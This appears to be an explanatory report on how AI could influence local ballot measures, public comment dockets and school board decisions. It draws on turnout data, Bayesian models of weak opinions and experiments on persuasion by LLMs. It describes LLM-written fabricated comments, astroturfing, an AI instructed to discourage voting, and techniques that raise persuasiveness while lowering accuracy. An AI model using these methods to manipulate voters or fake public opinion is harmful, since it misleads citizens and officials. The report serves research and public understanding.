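# How AI can influence local referendums, public comment dockets and school board decisions

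## Civic decisions that few people follow

In the United States, towns, counties and special districts ask voters to decide directly on bonds, taxes and zoning rules. Each of these questions is called a local measure. Federal agencies publish most new regulations in draft and invite the public to comment, and the draft and comments go into a public file called a docket. Voters also elect the boards that run local school districts. These decisions affect taxes, schools and safety, but few people usually take part in them, and many of those entitled to take part have no firm view. Artificial intelligence can affect the outcome by changing what voters think or by misleading officials about what the public thinks.

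### A town budget

On May 19, 2026, voters in Glocester, Rhode Island, decided whether to approve the town's budget. The Town of Glocester's *Financial Town Referendum* (2026) records 187 votes for and 88 against. Any registered voter in the town could take part, and 275 did. If 50 supporters had switched sides, the budget would have failed.

Turnout in local elections can be low even when the stakes are high. In Templeton, Massachusetts, voters rejected overrides, which are requests to raise property taxes past a limit in state law. Gardner Magazine reported in *The High Price of “No”* that 1,518 of 6,485 registered voters took part, and it expected cuts in town services to follow. In April 2025, 24.2% of registered voters in St. Joseph, Missouri, voted on a school bond and two board seats. News-Press NOW's *Voter turnout in St. Joseph hits 24% for election* described the election as high-profile.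 Some local officials seem to expect low turnout. After a New Hampshire town passed its 2026 zoning amendments, the Ledger-Transcript quoted the planning board chair as calling 791 voters "an okay number."

A town budget has no party label, so voters lack the cue that most Americans use in an unfamiliar contest. Those who have not read the budget or gone to a hearing must rely on the wording of the question, any local press coverage, and their neighbours' opinions.

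### A drawbridge rule

A federal agency decides on its own regulations, but the law requires it to consider the comments it receives. Anyone may send one, including residents, companies, trade unions and people with no connection to the matter.

In June 2026 the US Coast Guard proposed a rule for operating a drawbridge over the Wishkah River in Aberdeen, Washington, and took comments until July 16. The Federal Register's *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Wishkah River, Aberdeen, WA* (2026) shows one comment. A rule with much wider reach, on how the Department of Transportation writes and enforces its regulations, drew 18 comments in a month (Department of Transportation, 2026).

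Most proposed federal rules draw few or no comments. *Public Pressure*, a study of comments to federal agencies from 2005 to 2020, covers more than 25,000 proposed rules on Regulations.gov, the government's main website for comments. Over a third drew no comments, and about another third drew ten or fewer. Organised campaigns targeted only 816 of the 42,426 dockets that invited comments, but those 816 received 99% of all comments. The rest averaged about 13 each. Campaigns rarely target the Coast Guard or the Federal Aviation Administration, though both publish many rules, mostly on transport safety. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, a report on federal rulemaking, defines mass comments as a much larger number than the agency would normally receive, so the threshold varies by agency.

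At the other extreme, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, received about 25 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. Many came from mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets large numbers of people to send similar letters. This is lawful when the senders are real and consent. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Because 30.6 million of them went to the FCC, an average across dockets is a poor guide to a typical docket.

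Published comment totals can also be misleading. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that the totals on Regulations.gov did not always match the number of comments people had submitted. In July 2026 several news outlets reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) argued that the true number was probably close to the 50,000 or so that the government had already posted. If that is right, officials and others who used the reported total to gauge public feeling would have overestimated the number of comments about tenfold, even if none were fake.

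Commenters often know the subject. Spangher and colleagues used an AI system to sort the comments by expertise and found specialist knowledge in about 30% of them, and in nearly 10% of those from private individuals. They grouped near-identical comments before the analysis, so the share among all comments received is probably lower. Even so, the commenters on a typical docket seem closer to a small group of interested parties than to a sample of the public.

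### A school board dispute

School boards hire and fire superintendents, set budgets, and decide on curricula and matters such as when to reopen schools in a pandemic. Voters elect the board's members, and between elections residents can speak at meetings or write to the members.

Florida has had some of the most heated recent disputes. Brookings, a think tank, describes state and local conflicts over the Parental Rights in Education Act, which critics call the "Don't Say Gay" law. In 2022 Governor Ron DeSantis endorsed school board candidates for the first time. He also removed board members and appointed others. If such disputes changed who votes in school board elections, the change should show in Florida, but Brookings considers the question open. The best evidence it found was a 2024 study by Brian Jacob of about 500 large districts nationwide, which showed modest increases in turnout.

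Many voters get no campaign to learn from. *Few School Board Races Are Competitive. Here's Why* (Peetz Stephens, 2025) reports research finding that incumbents who run again are unopposed more often than not. Voters also don't closely resemble the families who use the schools. *Capturing Voter Turnout at the School District Level* (Shepardson, Lyon and colleagues, 2026) found that turnout in North Carolina averaged 61.4% among registered voters over 60 and 27.6% among those 35 or younger. A large part of the electorate is probably too old to have children at school and knows the schools from memory, tax bills and the news.

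### Turnout and skipped questions

No credible national average exists for school board elections, as Shepardson and colleagues point out, because most counties report results by county and most school districts do not follow county lines. Their own figures come from matching voters' home addresses to districts in two states, for elections from 2013 to 2022. North Carolina sets no single date for these elections, and the date made an enormous difference:

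| When the school board election took place | Elections | Average turnout |
|---|---|---|
| November of a presidential year | 155 | 69.3% |
| November of a midterm year | 230 | 47.3% |
| Spring of an even year | 132 | 24.1% |
| November of an odd year | 39 | 15.4% |
| Another month of an odd year | 4 | 12.1% |

Washington State holds its school board elections in November of odd years, yet turnout still averaged 41.1%. The state mails a ballot to every active voter, which may raise turnout. Part of the gap between the two states arises because the North Carolina figures include inactive registrations among eligible voters and the Washington figures do not.

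Turnout varied just as widely in the most recent local elections. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *2025 Municipal Elections Turnout* reports 17.3% across the autumn's three election dates, with 8% in September and just under 20% in November. Connecticut reached 35.9% in 2025, its highest local turnout since at least 2017, but CT Examiner's *Connecticut Voter Turnout Climbs in Local Elections, But Cities Lag* (2025) put Hartford, where only the school board was up for election, below 5%. In Marion County, Iowa, the local station KNIA/KRLS (2025) reported 23% turnout for the city and school election, compared with 78% for the presidential election a year earlier.

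In Newark, New Jersey, turnout was about 3% in an April school board election, according to Chalkbeat's *Newark’s low turnout in school board elections*, and a slate backed by the mayor has dominated every board race since 2016. Participation was higher in Chicago, which held its first school board election alongside the 2024 presidential vote. More than half of the city's voters marked a choice in the board election, according to Chalkbeat's *‘Pretty impressive’* (2024).

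Some voters who are counted in turnout leave the lower contests on their ballot blank, which political scientists call roll-off. In the 75 North Carolina school board elections where Shepardson and colleagues could measure it, roll-off was at most 4.7 percentage points when the board shared a ballot with national or state offices, and 1.4 points otherwise. It can be higher on long ballots. AZPM's *Which races did Arizonans skip on their ballot?* (2024) found that about 1% of Arizona voters skipped the presidential race that year and nearly a quarter skipped the least popular contest. An initiative on abortion was among the least skipped items, so voters do not skip ballot questions simply because they are questions. Roll-off may also be declining. States United's *Voter Turnout in 2024 Remained High in Key States* reports that the number of people voting only at the top of the ballot fell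 in many states that year.

For most local questions, the election date affects the number of votes cast far more than roll-off does. Citizens Union's *Down Ballot Races and Even Year Local Elections* (2025) reports that in New York, ballot proposals in even years consistently receive more votes than anything on an odd-year ballot, including the New York City mayor's race. But many voters in a presidential election first see the local question in the booth, while most people who turn out in May for a town budget come because of the budget.

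### Weak priors

A weak prior is an opinion held with little information or confidence, so new information easily changes it. The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

How closely people follow a local decision is separate from how firmly they hold a view on it. A parent can go to every hearing on a school closure and remain unsure whether it is a good idea. A taxpayer who votes against every bond on principle may never read one, and a leaflet about a particular bond's merits is unlikely to change that vote. Turnout figures don't measure either attention or strength of opinion. Someone who stays home may be busy, content with either result, or certain of the answer and sure that it will win anyway.

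Survey evidence on the difference is thin. Sister District (2024), a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures, compared people who rarely or never vote in state legislative races with people who always or usually do. The two groups had similar priorities, with 60% of each ranking federal elections first and 22% and 21%, respectively, ranking local elections first. But those who rarely or never voted in legislative races were more likely to say that they didn't know enough to vote in them and that they had held back for fear of choosing the wrong candidate. These answers are self-reported and concern candidates for state office, so they apply to a zoning question only by analogy. They do suggest that some blank ballots come from people who know that their priors are weak.

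If that is right, low turnout makes persuasion harder, because the people who vote probably have firmer views than their neighbours. But it also makes each changed mind matter more, as Glocester's margin of 99 votes shows. An outsider hoping to swing such a vote could try to persuade regular voters, or look for residents without firm views and give them a reason to turn up.

### Two routes of influence

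Changing voters' opinions can affect local measures and school board elections. Between elections, school boards make decisions after hearing from the public, as agencies do with a docket, so someone can also influence them by misrepresenting public opinion.

Misrepresentation here means inventing support or opposition. A fabricated comment is sent in the name of an invented person, or of a real person who did not agree to it. Astroturfing is the broader practice of making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public feeling. A comment that someone sends to an agency in their own name is real, even if an advertisement persuaded them or a chatbot helped with the wording.

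Weak priors also matter on this route because, when few people have a settled view, officials have little to check a false one against. *Public Pressure* observes that voting, attending hearings and commenting are often the only information decision-makers have about what the public wants, since many rulemaking questions have no matching opinion poll. It also notes that most people may learn of a given policy, and take a position on it, only because a campaign reached them. In the Wishkah River docket, a single fabricated comment would have made up half the record. But hardly anyone has a motive to fake opinion about a drawbridge, and on the most contested dockets a few thousand fake comments would be a small share of the total. The vulnerable cases are probably those in between, where money is at stake and the public has not noticed.

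Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text and hold conversations. With them, it takes less work to write a message, tailor it to a particular reader or to the person who supposedly wrote it, and keep up separate conversations with thousands of people.

Spangher and colleagues had five models comment on proposed rules from 558 dockets and compared the results with comments people had sent in. Between 65% and 82% of the models' framings and stylistic features matched those of a human commenter on the same docket, but only 18% to 30% of their claims did. When told to write as a labour union, the models changed their stance but still argued mostly about procedure and cost, whereas real unions talk a great deal about safety. Officials would learn few new facts about a rule from such comments, but could more easily mistake them for genuine ones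 when judging who supports the rule and how strongly. All five models are well behind the best now available, so the gap in substance may have narrowed since.

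## Why weakly held opinions move further

Two residents can read the same leaflet about a school bond with equal care, and one may change her mind much more than the other if she held her original opinion less firmly. Bayes' rule, the standard statistical method for combining a belief with new evidence, offers a simple explanation. Political scientists have drawn similar conclusions from surveys and campaign experiments, but they have also found effects that the rule leaves out.

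### Averaging an opinion with a message

Put support for the bond on a scale from 0 to 100. A resident's opinion is a best guess with some spread around it. The leaflet also has a position and a spread, which is wide if the resident doubts the source. If both spreads follow the usual bell curve, and the leaflet adds something the resident did not already know, the new opinion is a weighted average:

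new opinion = (p × old opinion + q × message) ÷ (p + q)

The weight p is the precision of the old opinion, and q is the precision of the message. Precision is one over the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A vague opinion has a large variance, so it gets little weight.

Suppose both residents start at 50, so a poll would record the same answer for each, and the leaflet argues for 80 with a standard deviation of 40. The first resident has a weak prior, with a standard deviation of 30. The leaflet gets 36% of the weight, so she moves 36% of the way from 50 to 80 and ends at about 60.8. Her neighbour has thought about school bonds for years, and his prior has a standard deviation of 8. For him the leaflet gets less than 4% of the weight, and he ends at about 51.2. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data.

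People also move less when they trust the source less. If the first resident learned that a building contractor had paid for the leaflet, she might double the standard deviation she assigns to it, to 80, and would then move only to 53.7. Each message also reduces the effect of the next. The original leaflet lowers the resident's standard deviation from 30 to 24, so a second, independent leaflet arguing for 80 would move her about 5 points, compared with nearly 11 for the first.

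### People without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers reflect almost no real opinion. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with 10 in 20 if everyone had answered at random. Answers about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity fitted the pattern expected if some people never changed their views and everyone else answered at random. Converse also found that different people held real opinions on different issues, and he called the people with real opinions on a given issue an "issue public".

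Other researchers thought Converse had gone too far. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply, used the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, because a true attitude can produce somewhat different answers on different days. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people are conflicted on most political issues. A resident may want both better classrooms and lower taxes, and her answer depends on which she has just been thinking about.

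Both accounts imply a wide spread around the resident's best guess, but they suggest different ways to change her opinion. She needs an argument if she has never thought about the bond, but if she already has conflicting thoughts about it, a reminder of one of them may be enough. The effect of that reminder may wear off.

John Zaller built these ideas into a theory called the receive-accept-sample model. *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, lists its four assumptions. People who engage more with an issue receive more of the messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their existing leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily than old ones, and people answer a question by averaging the thoughts that come to mind. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, quotes Zaller as saying that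 people too poorly informed to spot the political cues "tend to uncritically accept whatever ideas they encounter."

But people with weakly held opinions encounter fewer ideas, because those who pay no attention to an issue also miss messages about it. Suppose that everyone like the firm neighbour reads the leaflet, but only one in ten people like the first resident does. The average shift is then about 1.2 points in his group and 1.1 in hers, so targeting people with weak opinions loses its advantage. The easiest people to move are probably those who follow the issue but remain unsure.

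A town budget rarely gets a campaign intense enough to reach nearly everyone. *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory, explains that awareness makes less difference when a message is very intense and familiar, because even the least attentive people then receive it and can connect it with their basic values.

### Shortcuts

People can know little about a measure and still have a firm view of it. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that badly informed people who knew where the insurance industry stood on each initiative voted much like well-informed people.

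The difference was largest on Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sponsored. Voters who knew little but had the shortcut came within 1 percentage point of the best-informed group, while those who knew little and lacked the shortcut differed from it by 49 points. The survey's scoring gave some credit for blank answers, which made people who knew little look better informed. When only the answers people gave are counted, the two gaps are about 3 and 36 points, so the pattern is weaker but still present.

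In the formula, a trusted endorsement is a message with a small standard deviation. Suppose the first resident learns that a group she trusts opposes the bond, a message she places at 20 with a standard deviation of 10. Her opinion moves from 50 to 23, and its standard deviation falls to about 9.5. She is now almost as hard to move as her neighbour, though she has read nothing about the bond.

A shortcut helps a voter only if it is accurate. In *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia (1991) showed that rational voters who lack certain information can vote for the option that leads to their least preferred outcome, which well-funded interests can exploit. In 1988 insurers spent over $65 million, some of it through groups that looked pro-consumer, against about $2 million from consumer activists. Even so, in October the Los Angeles Times' *The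 Times Poll* found 50% for Nader's measure and 34% against, while the industry's own no-fault plan trailed by 28% to 55%. Voters deciding on a town zoning rule may have neither auniquely familiar advocate like Nader nor an unpopular industry to guide them.

### Experiments in real campaigns

If weak priors make people easier to persuade, campaigns should do better on ballot measures than in races between a Democrat and a Republican, where the party label settles the matter for most voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, provide the best evidence on this. They pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits and advertising, and ran nine more studies of their own. The pooled results from the earlier experiments give the effect on the vote in percentage points:

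| Type of contest and timing | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

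The best estimate is that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800 close to a general election and about one in 30 on ballot measures. The average effect in primaries is larger still, but its confidence interval includes zero, so the evidence for an effect on ballot measures is stronger.

Kalla and Broockman's own studies provided more than ten times as much evidence on personal contact as all the earlier ones, measured by precision, the same quantity as in the formula. Their experiments in the last two months of the 2016 campaign again found an average effect of about zero.

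In one of those experiments, canvassers in North Carolina talked with voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left flyers about two other contests in the same election. The flyers raised support by roughly 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court and by 3 or 4 points in the race for governor, where the candidates had party labels. Only the court result was statistically significant. Some people may have answered the survey with the flyer still in front of them, so both figures could be too high.

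The near-zero average in general elections had exceptions. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group used a survey to find voters who shared its position, many of whom did not know that their Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. Mail correcting the mistake moved their votes by about 4 points. This fits the formula, since these voters cared about the issue and were wrong about a fact. But most voters don't answer surveys, so few campaigns could find enough people this way. Kalla and Broockman also warn that the few positive results may be flukes.

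Of the 23 estimates behind the ballot measure figure, 12 come from a single experiment with mail. In that experiment, the effect was 1.6 points on a property tax question and 0.4 on one about school boards, both well below the overall average. The pooled analysis also didn't compare voters by how firm their opinions were beforehand. Ballot measures differ from general elections both in lacking party labels and in how much news people have already absorbed, and the averages can't separate the two. The experiments also predate conversational AI, which researchers have since tested on Massachusetts ballot measures.

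A 3-point effect changes few votes in a very small electorate. If a campaign had reached all 275 voters in Glocester's budget referendum and achieved the average effect, it would have changed about nine votes, but it needed 50.

### Opposition, doubt and time

Opposing messages cancel in the formula. If the first resident reads a leaflet arguing for 80 and then an equally credible one arguing for 20, she ends where she began, at 50. But she is now harder to move, because her standard deviation has fallen to about 21. A third leaflet arguing for 80 would take her only to 56.3. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended his model to two opposing flows of messages in this way.

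Kalla and Broockman argue that the campaign contact they studied had zero effect in general elections because voters had already heard both sides by election day and kept what they wanted. Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out would not explain the result, because the experiments assigned individual voters at random and the other side could not reply only to those the campaign had contacted. On many local measures, only one side pays for leaflets, or neither does, so a one-sided campaign could have more effect than in a contested race.

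A shift in opinion must also change someone's vote to affect the result. Many people who are unsure about a measure vote no, because a no usually leaves things as they are. Suppose the first resident would approve new borrowing only if her support passed 65. The leaflet moves her by almost 11 points, to 60.8, and she still votes no. Her neighbour hardly moves and also votes no. This tendency favours opponents of a bond, who only need to keep people in doubt. A large effect in an opinion survey can therefore overstate the effect on the result.

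The formula has no place for forgetting, and this is probably its worst fault as a description of people. In the experiments that followed voters over time, early effects in general elections mostly vanished:

- Mail in state legislative races raised support by 3 points at first. The effect was gone when researchers asked the same people again closer to the election.
- Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised support by about 5 points, and the gain disappeared within a week.
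- Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race raised support by about 6 points in late summer, with nothing left by election day. The same canvassing had no effect when repeated later in the campaign.

Zaller's model explains the pattern better than Bayes' rule. If a message works by bringing one thought to the top of the mind, its effect should fade as other thoughts replace it. No one knows whether persuasion on ballot measures fades as quickly, because all the ballot measure experiments took place close to the vote. Kalla and Broockman expect some decay there too. In a Philadelphia mayoral primary, which also lacked a party cue, they measured an effect of 11 points about a week after canvassing and 9 points in the final week of the campaign. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. For a local measure, how quickly the effect fades may matter little, since a campaign can send its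 message in the last few days before the vote.

### The data centre votes

Data centres should have been a good subject for persuasion. These large buildings full of computers, many of which now run AI, were until recently "a fairly obscure land use" (Sanchez, 2026, *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*), and most voters had no reason to think about where to build one.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, reports that the six earlier local votes had all favoured limits too. The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

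A habit of voting no can't account for this, because in 27 of the 40 cases voters approved a measure to limit or oppose development. Five of these measures were full bans, 12 were partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums. In the other 13 cases, voters defeated measures in favour of development, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. A general preference for keeping things as they are could still explain both results, since approving a ban and rejecting a rezoning both keep the data centre out.

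Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, so there were fewer independent tests than the total suggests. Sanchez cites a September count in which 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. Opposition also extended beyond those towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

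A lopsided vote is weak evidence of how firmly people hold their opinions. About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on facilities drawing more than 25 megawatts, but many of them may have been only mildly persuaded. Actions outside the polling booth are better evidence, because people don't usually try to remove a council member over a question they have barely considered. Besides gathering signatures for the petitions, residents had started 42 efforts to recall a total of 80 local officials over data centre projects by early October.

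The formula can produce this change. Suppose the first resident, still at 50 with a standard deviation of 30, hears ten independent messages against data centres, each at 80 on a scale of support for limits. She ends at about 75 with a standard deviation below 12. A developer's leaflet at 20 would then move her only about 4 points, compared with nearly 11 at the start. But neighbours often repeat the same story, and ten repetitions carry less information than ten separate reports. People who treat the repetitions as independent will become surer than they should.

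But some of the opposition may have been firm all along. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, concedes that his earlier work neglected issue publics and latent opinions, which may not show up in polls until something brings them out. His example is hatred of taxes, which political leaders did not create and often choose not to challenge. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters complained about electricity costs, land use and local control. Trapnell adds water and noise. Voters had presumably disliked higher bills for years, even though data centres were new to most of them.

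Voters may already have firm views on an unfamiliar local measure if it touches on a familiar grievance, leaving only their opinions about the details weak and easier to manipulate. National politics can also bring a local issue to people who ignore local news. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his winning Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers."

Sanchez does not think AI caused the frustration behind the November votes. Any campaign for a new data centre, whether or not it used AI, would now meet much firmer opposition than it would have a year or two ago. In December 2025, for example, the county commission in Palm Beach County, Florida, had a proposed data centre on its consent agenda, which is for quick and uncontroversial items. The following July, after a meeting of more than 12 hours, the commissioners rejected it by five votes to one.

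## Experiments on AI persuasion about measures and unfamiliar issues

Canvassers in the campaign experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled could answer a voter's objections, but only one door at a time. An LLM can hold thousands of such conversations at once. In December 2025, two large studies, one of which included a real ballot measure, reported how much these conversations change people's opinions.

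### A ballot measure on psychedelics

In November 2024 Massachusetts voted on Question 4, which would have legalised psilocybin and four other psychedelics for people aged 21 and over. A licensed "facilitator" would have provided them as part of treatment, and shops could not have sold them, according to Axios' *What to know about Massachusetts' psychedelics ballot question* (2024). Most voters had probably never needed to form an opinion on the subject.

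Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion on 501 people in the state shortly before the vote. Each participant read an explanation of the question, marked a position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), and wrote down their reasons. The researchers gave the AI those reasons and told it to argue for a yes or a no in short, conversational replies. In the control group, the AI instead tried to convince people that cats are better than dogs, so chatting with a persuasive AI can't by itself explain the difference between the groups.

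The comparison depended on where people started:

| Starting position | People | Comparison | Difference in support afterwards | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | AI arguing yes, against the control chat | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | AI arguing yes, against AI arguing no | +22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Above 80 | 209 | AI arguing no, against the control chat | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

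The figure for the middle group is the gap between the effects of two AIs that argued opposite sides. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points. But the middle group had no control chat, so one AI may have caused most of the gap.

The conversations also changed opinions on related questions, mostly those closest to the measure. In the middle group, the gap between people who talked to one AI and those who talked to the other was 16 points on legalising psychedelics in general, 9 on legalising drugs and 5 on synthetic drugs. On cannabis, which Massachusetts shops already sell, the gap was under 3 points and could be due to chance.

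The participants were not typical of the people who voted. Among them, strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents two to one, yet the measure lost. With 90% of votes counted, the tally was 56.9% to 43.1% against, according to Filter's *Massachusetts Voters Reject Psychedelic Legalization Measure*.

### The same method with candidates

Lin and colleagues had already tried the method on the presidential race. In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Half discussed the policy they cared about most, and half the personal quality they most wanted in a president. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI and people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI differed by 2.9 points on a scale from 0 (strong Harris) to 100 (strong Trump).

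The 22.7-point gap on Question 4 is nearly eight times the presidential figure, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The Massachusetts figure leaves out people with extreme positions, while the presidential figure includes everyone. Many participants in the presidential experiment started at 0 or 100, where an AI that agreed with them could not move them further. Even so, strong opponents of Question 4 moved about 15 points, far more than people moved on the presidential race.

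The experiments don't fit a simple rule that opinions are firm about candidates and weak about ballot measures. The U.S. results seem to match the theory of weak priors, since by 2024 nearly everyone had an opinion of Trump and hardly anyone had studied the regulation of psilocybin. But the researchers then ran the experiment in two national elections in 2025 and found much larger effects for candidates. The gap between the opposing AIs was 10.0 points in Canada, where Mark Carney faced Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points in Poland, where Rafał Trzaskowski faced Karol Nawrocki. Both contests were prominent and heavily covered in the news, and voters could tell where the candidates stood politically.

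Several other things differed between the American experiment and the later ones. The study's published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), gives the researchers' own candidates for an explanation:

- American participants had probably heard more about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, than Canadians and Poles had heard about their candidates.
- The American race had two main parties, while the other two countries have several.
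- The researchers told the American AI to win over opponents and also to discourage them from voting. An argument that Harris would be the better president sits awkwardly beside an argument that voting is pointless. They dropped the second instruction in Canada and Poland.

The topics also differed, since everyone in Canada and Poland discussed policy, but this explains little. The American regression results imply a gap of about 3.8 points when people discussed policy and 1.9 when they discussed personal qualities, so even the policy conversations fell well short of 10 points.

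If prior exposure explains the results, a more precise version of the weak-prior theory would still hold, in which people's views are firmer the more they have already heard about a particular person or question. Carney and Nawrocki were both new to national politics, though their opponents were not. The experiments can't separate this explanation from the other two, because all three conditions changed together.

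### Position, involvement and confidence

The averaging formula gives a rough way to compare the groups. If two equally credible AIs argue for 0 and 100, the gap in points between their audiences equals the percentage weight people give the message. By this measure, the middle group in Massachusetts gave the AI about 23% of the weight, Canadians and Poles about 10%, and Americans thinking about the presidency about 3%. If the strong opponents of Question 4 started near 10 and the strong supporters near 90, the opponents gave it about 16% and the supporters about 6%.

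The people in the middle seem to have had the weakest prior beliefs, but the researchers grouped people by position, which is only a proxy for certainty. The apparent difference between opponents and supporters is also weakly supported, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Political involvement is a somewhat better stand-in. In exploratory analyses, people who were more involved in politics changed their views less, though the highly involved still shifted by a statistically significant amount. People who trusted AI changed their views more. There was also some sign that older people changed theirs less. If that holds up, the experiments may overstate how much AI could sway local elections, where older residents make up a large share of the electorate.

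Chatbots can also change how confident people are. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some participants a chatbot called BallotBot to learn about ballot initiatives and gave others a traditional voter guide. The chatbot's users were about half as likely to be highly confident in wrong answers. Losing false confidence is good for voters, but it also makes them easier to persuade with later messages, for better or worse.

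### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The second study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, is far larger and is closer to local measures because it concerns issues instead of candidates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers mainly compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

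The models that companies had already trained for public use moved opinion by about 10 points on average. The most persuasive model in its standard form, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8 points. These effects are similar to those in Massachusetts, and people had presumably thought little about many of the 707 positions.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.1 and 6.9 points, while talking with the same models moved people about 3 to 3.6 points further. A leaflet can therefore be roughly two-thirds as persuasive as a chat, if someone reads it.

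Hackenburg and colleagues then measured what made the conversations more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training the model | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion-scoring model, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

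The persuasion-scoring model learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. Training a model only to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no reliable difference to persuasion.

The effect of size is less certain than the table suggests. The effect was clear among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, but not among commercial models, which companies refine by different and undisclosed methods. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by about 3 points. All of these models are now well behind the best ones. If the trend for size holds, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power would gain only about 3 points, though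 better training methods could add more.

The weak result for personal information goes against the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to what it knows about them. In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, too, telling the AI to ignore the participant's views and use arguments for a general audience reduced the effect by less than 2 points, which could be chance. If this applies to local measures, a campaign would gain little by buying data about residents and could send everyone much the same arguments.

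Forbidding the AI to use facts and evidence made a much larger difference. The gap between the opposing AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The AI used analogies and stories instead, such as comparing Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water. The drop fits the idea that people with weak prior views change them when they learn something new. It also suggests a limit on persuasion about local questions, because an AI may find little to cite about a town's sewer bond.

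The most persuasive setup combined several of these methods. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that this setup moved opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Those people started further from the AI's position, so giving its message the same weight would shift them more. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that they had weaker priors.

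### Accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims using other LLMs and professional fact-checkers. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. As Vargiu and Nai put it, the models that gave the most information were the most convincing and the most prone to error.

In the candidate experiments, most of the AI's statements were accurate, but the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. On Question 4, a referee's summary in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* describes the information from both sides as accurate.

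Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AI as equally persuasive "when they're telling the truth or lying." Lin and colleagues found no link between accuracy and persuasion, but they did not assign some participants to hear true claims and others to hear false ones, so their result does not show that falsehoods persuade people. A model pressed for more facts may run out of accurate ones and add false ones, which would lower its accuracy without being what changed anyone's mind.

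An error could still do more damage in a town vote than in a presidential race. If a chatbot overstates the cost of a school bond, perhaps only a dozen people in town know the right figure, and they may never learn that their neighbours got a wrong one.

### How long the effects lasted

In the American presidential experiment, about a third of the effect remained a month later. This is the best-known result on persistence, but it can't show how long the Question 4 effect lasted.

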